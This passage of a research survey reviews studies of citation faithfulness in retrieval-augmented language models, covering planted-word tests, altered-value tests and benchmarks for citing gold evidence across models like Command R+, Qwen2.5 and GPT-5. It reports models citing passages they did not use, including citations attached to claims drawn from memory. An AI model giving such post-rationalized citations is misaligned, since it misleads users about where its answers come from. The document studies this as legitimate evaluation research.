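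*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same three rates, and the 2025 version adds a check on whether the altered passages lack the claim. When the model received only the altered passage it had cited, it reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases. When it received all the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 41%. The altered passages are clearly weaker sources, but the model reproduced the statement surprisingly rarely even with the original ones. The experiments did not include a run without passages, so some of these statements may have come from the model's memory.

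The main weakness is that a citation to the altered passage doesn't show where the answer came from. Command R+ may have taken the name Carl Weathers from a genuine source and then cited every passage containing it. In that case, only its citation of the altered passage would be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

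The 57% is also harder to interpret because the model had already judged those passages relevant. A passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes close to supporting the claim. A random passage, such as one about Nixon's speech, doesn't, so the 12% for random passages is clearer evidence that the model matches words when it cites.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model couldn't just add the altered passage to a list of citations. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although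 the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

When a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited was altered, the citation moved to it for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The reason for RAGTruth's low rate is unclear, because its answers are longer than those in the other three datasets and it also uses other web pages where they use Wikipedia.

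These rates are well below 57%. The one-citation rule probably explains part of the difference, because Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another without dropping any. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every trial, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

They added a control in which they planted nothing. For uncited passages, the control rate is zero, because the prompt is then identical to the original and the model runs without random sampling. The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its answer after planting, compared with 100% by definition without planting, so this measure shows no increase from planting. Planting did raise the share of these passages cited for the right sentence, by 11 to 20 points.

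On the Wikipedia questions, four words planted in the wrong passage can shift about one citation in seven to that passage. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly this share of citations is unfaithful, but it is unknown how many are unfaithful when no words are planted. They also point out that the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so the model could be citing it because it was instructed to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

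The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model, which is unsurprising because the reward didn't depend on which passages they cited. One, R-Search, did slightly worse on RAGTruth, where the rate rose from 2.9% to 5.9%. But the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, and the agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching for their own.

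Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citations depend on word matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B attaches a citation. They found that these decisions rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing.

### Changing a value in the passages

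For a citation to be faithful, the model should also change its statement, or get it from another source, if someone alters the relevant fact in the cited passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by replacing a number, usually a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

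The study tested six open models on 800 questions. The table shows how often each model kept the original value and how often it attached a citation to the claim.

| Model | Kept the original value | Cited, among claims that kept it | Cited, among claims that followed the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
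| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. The sources can't have supported the remembered values, because the researchers had removed those values from every passage. This is good evidence that a citation from these models doesn't show whether they used a passage.

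The rates in the first column are less certain as estimates of ordinary behaviour. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original year 4.6% of the time when the false one was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Part of the rate therefore comes from models rejecting implausible dates, which ordinary passages rarely contain. The rate may also be too low, because models often follow an altered passage even when they know the original value. Qwen2.5 7B followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 values it could state without any documents.

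An early version of the test also made the problem look about twice as large as it was. It changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. A model that read the year in the title therefore appeared to have recalled it from memory.

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage implies the statement. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker couldn't distinguish claims the model made from memory from its other claims (the AUC was between 45% and 55%, where 50% is chance). They argue that checks of support can't detect post-rationalization, because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This must be true when the passage and the model's memory agree, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, since the altered passages contradicted the remembered values.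 For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 remembered claims and 96.5% of the others. Searching the passage for that value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checker apparently failed to detect the changed dates.

Neither of these newer studies includes a current commercial model. Anyone could run the value test on one, because it requires only the model's written answers.

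### Citations with gold and retrieved documents

Better evidence doesn't necessarily lead to better citations. *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models* (Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2024) compared gold and retrieved documents using a 3-billion-parameter model and questions from HAGRID. The model received either the gold passages, about 2.7 per question, or the top two search results. A checking model judged whether the passages supported each statement in the answer.

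| Measure | Retrieved documents | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference answer (BLEU) | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| Statements supported by any passage in the prompt | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Statements supported by a passage they cite | 41.9% | 42.8% |
| Citations that match the reference answer's citations | 36.2% | 75.3% |

Gold documents brought the answers much closer to the reference answers, but barely changed how often a cited passage supported its statement. With either gold or retrieved documents, about 80% of statements were supported by something in the prompt, but only about 42% were supported by a passage they cited. The model therefore often wrote a supported statement without citing a passage that supported it. The large rise in the last row is mostly due to retrieval, since a model can't cite a gold document it didn't receive.

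When the researchers supplied more retrieved documents, most of the citation scores fell, although the prompt as a whole supported the answers about as well as before. Searching for sources after writing the answer gave the worst results, with only 26.7% of statements supported by their citations. The model was very small, and the automatic scores correlated only modestly (0.36) with human judgments of attribution on HAGRID's reference answers. The scores also measure only whether the cited passages support the statements, not whether the model used those passages to write them.

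### Requiring the answer and all the evidence

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tests stronger models with a stricter measure. The model returns its answer with the numbers of the lines that support it. If $G_i$ is the set of gold lines for question *i* and $C_i$ is the set of lines the model cites, the joint score is

$$\text{joint} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]\cdot \mathbf{1}[G_i \subseteq C_i]$$

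An answer counts only if it is correct and the model cites every gold line. Extra citations carry no penalty. The table shows the results on the questions about news articles when the prompt included every gold article plus 20 others. The first three models answered 50 questions and the others about 200.

| Model | Correct answer | All gold lines cited | Both | Drop from requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
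| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 35% | 30% | 58.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 3% | 2% | 52 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 42.7 |

The first three models' accuracy falls by 50 to 74 points when they must also cite every required fact. Part of the drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because citing every fact is much harder than citing some of them.

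The drop is also weak evidence that the models failed to use the facts they didn't cite. If an incomplete citation meant that the model had missed some of the evidence, complete citations should be more common with correct answers than with wrong ones. But across the first three models, 32 of 123 correct answers (26%) had complete citations, compared with 11 of 27 wrong answers (41%). The sample is too small to show that wrong answers really had complete citations more often, but there is no sign that correct answers did.

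Comparing joint scores for gold and retrieved evidence is misleading. GPT-5's joint score was 34% with four retrieved passages and 28% with all the gold articles, even though the four passages contained all the gold facts for only 14% of the questions. The scoring apparently doesn't require the model to cite facts that the search missed, since they aren't in the prompt.

### Citing one fact out of two

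In a separate test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* hid two facts in book text of up to a million characters. One line might state that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the other that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. The question is which character can't eat brandade. The table shows how often each model cited each line.

| Model | Line about the character | Line about the food or drink |
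|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both lines almost every time, so they can give complete citations even in very long prompts. Their much lower scores on the news questions may be partly due to the labels. News articles often repeat a fact, and a model gets no credit if it cites a sentence that states the same fact as the labeled one.

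GPT-4o cited the line about the character 71% of the time and the line about the food or drink only 21%. It may have used both lines but cited only the one naming the character, perhaps because that line seemed to be the source of the answer. Or it may have learned in training that brandade contains fish, and so needed only the line about Stuart. Citing only that line would then be faithful, but the strict score would penalize it.

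To help separate these explanations, the researchers also ran a version in which the food or drink fact contradicts common knowledge. For example, one line claims that falafel contains minced lamb, and the model has to work out that a vegan can't eat it. The model can't get this fact from memory, so a model that leaves out facts it already knows should now cite that line more often.

Citations of that line instead fell by 4.6 points on average. The average share of correct answers fell from 76.2% when the facts agreed with common knowledge to 69.2% when they didn't, and the joint score fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Dividing these averages suggests that about 65% of correct answers had complete citations in the first case and about 64% in the second, so prior knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for the missing citations. The models may have used the second line without citing it, or they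 may have guessed, since the only character with a stated diet is an obvious answer to a question about who can't eat something.

The paper says the gap between answer accuracy and the joint score widens under contradiction, but in these averages it narrows slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points. The joint score fell by about 13 points for GPT-4.1 but only from 73% to 70% for GLM-5.2.

The most direct way to check whether a model used a line it didn't cite would be to remove or change that line and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model relied on the line without citing it. An unchanged answer would be as ambiguous as in other removal tests.

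### Whether asking for citations improves answers

Asking for citations had mixed effects on the news questions and on the book test when the text contained only the line about the character. Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters. GPT-4o lost 25 to 44 points on the harder questions at lengths from 200,000 to 500,000 characters, although each of these figures comes from only 16 trials.

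Unlike the other prompt in the book test, the one that asks for citations also tells the model to use only the supplied text and to answer "NA" if the text isn't sufficient. The harder questions require outside knowledge, such as the fact that a cappuccino contains milk, so a model that follows this instruction strictly should answer "NA". This may explain some of GPT-4o's losses.

Reasoning briefly before answering helped more consistently than citing. Adding a request for up to three sentences of reasoning to the citation prompt raised accuracy on the harder questions for every model, by 12.3 points on average. Accuracy was 27.2 points higher with a prompt that asked for reasoning without citations than with the citation prompt. But the reasoning prompt also dropped the strict instruction and the required output format, so the extra gain doesn't show that citing itself makes answers worse.
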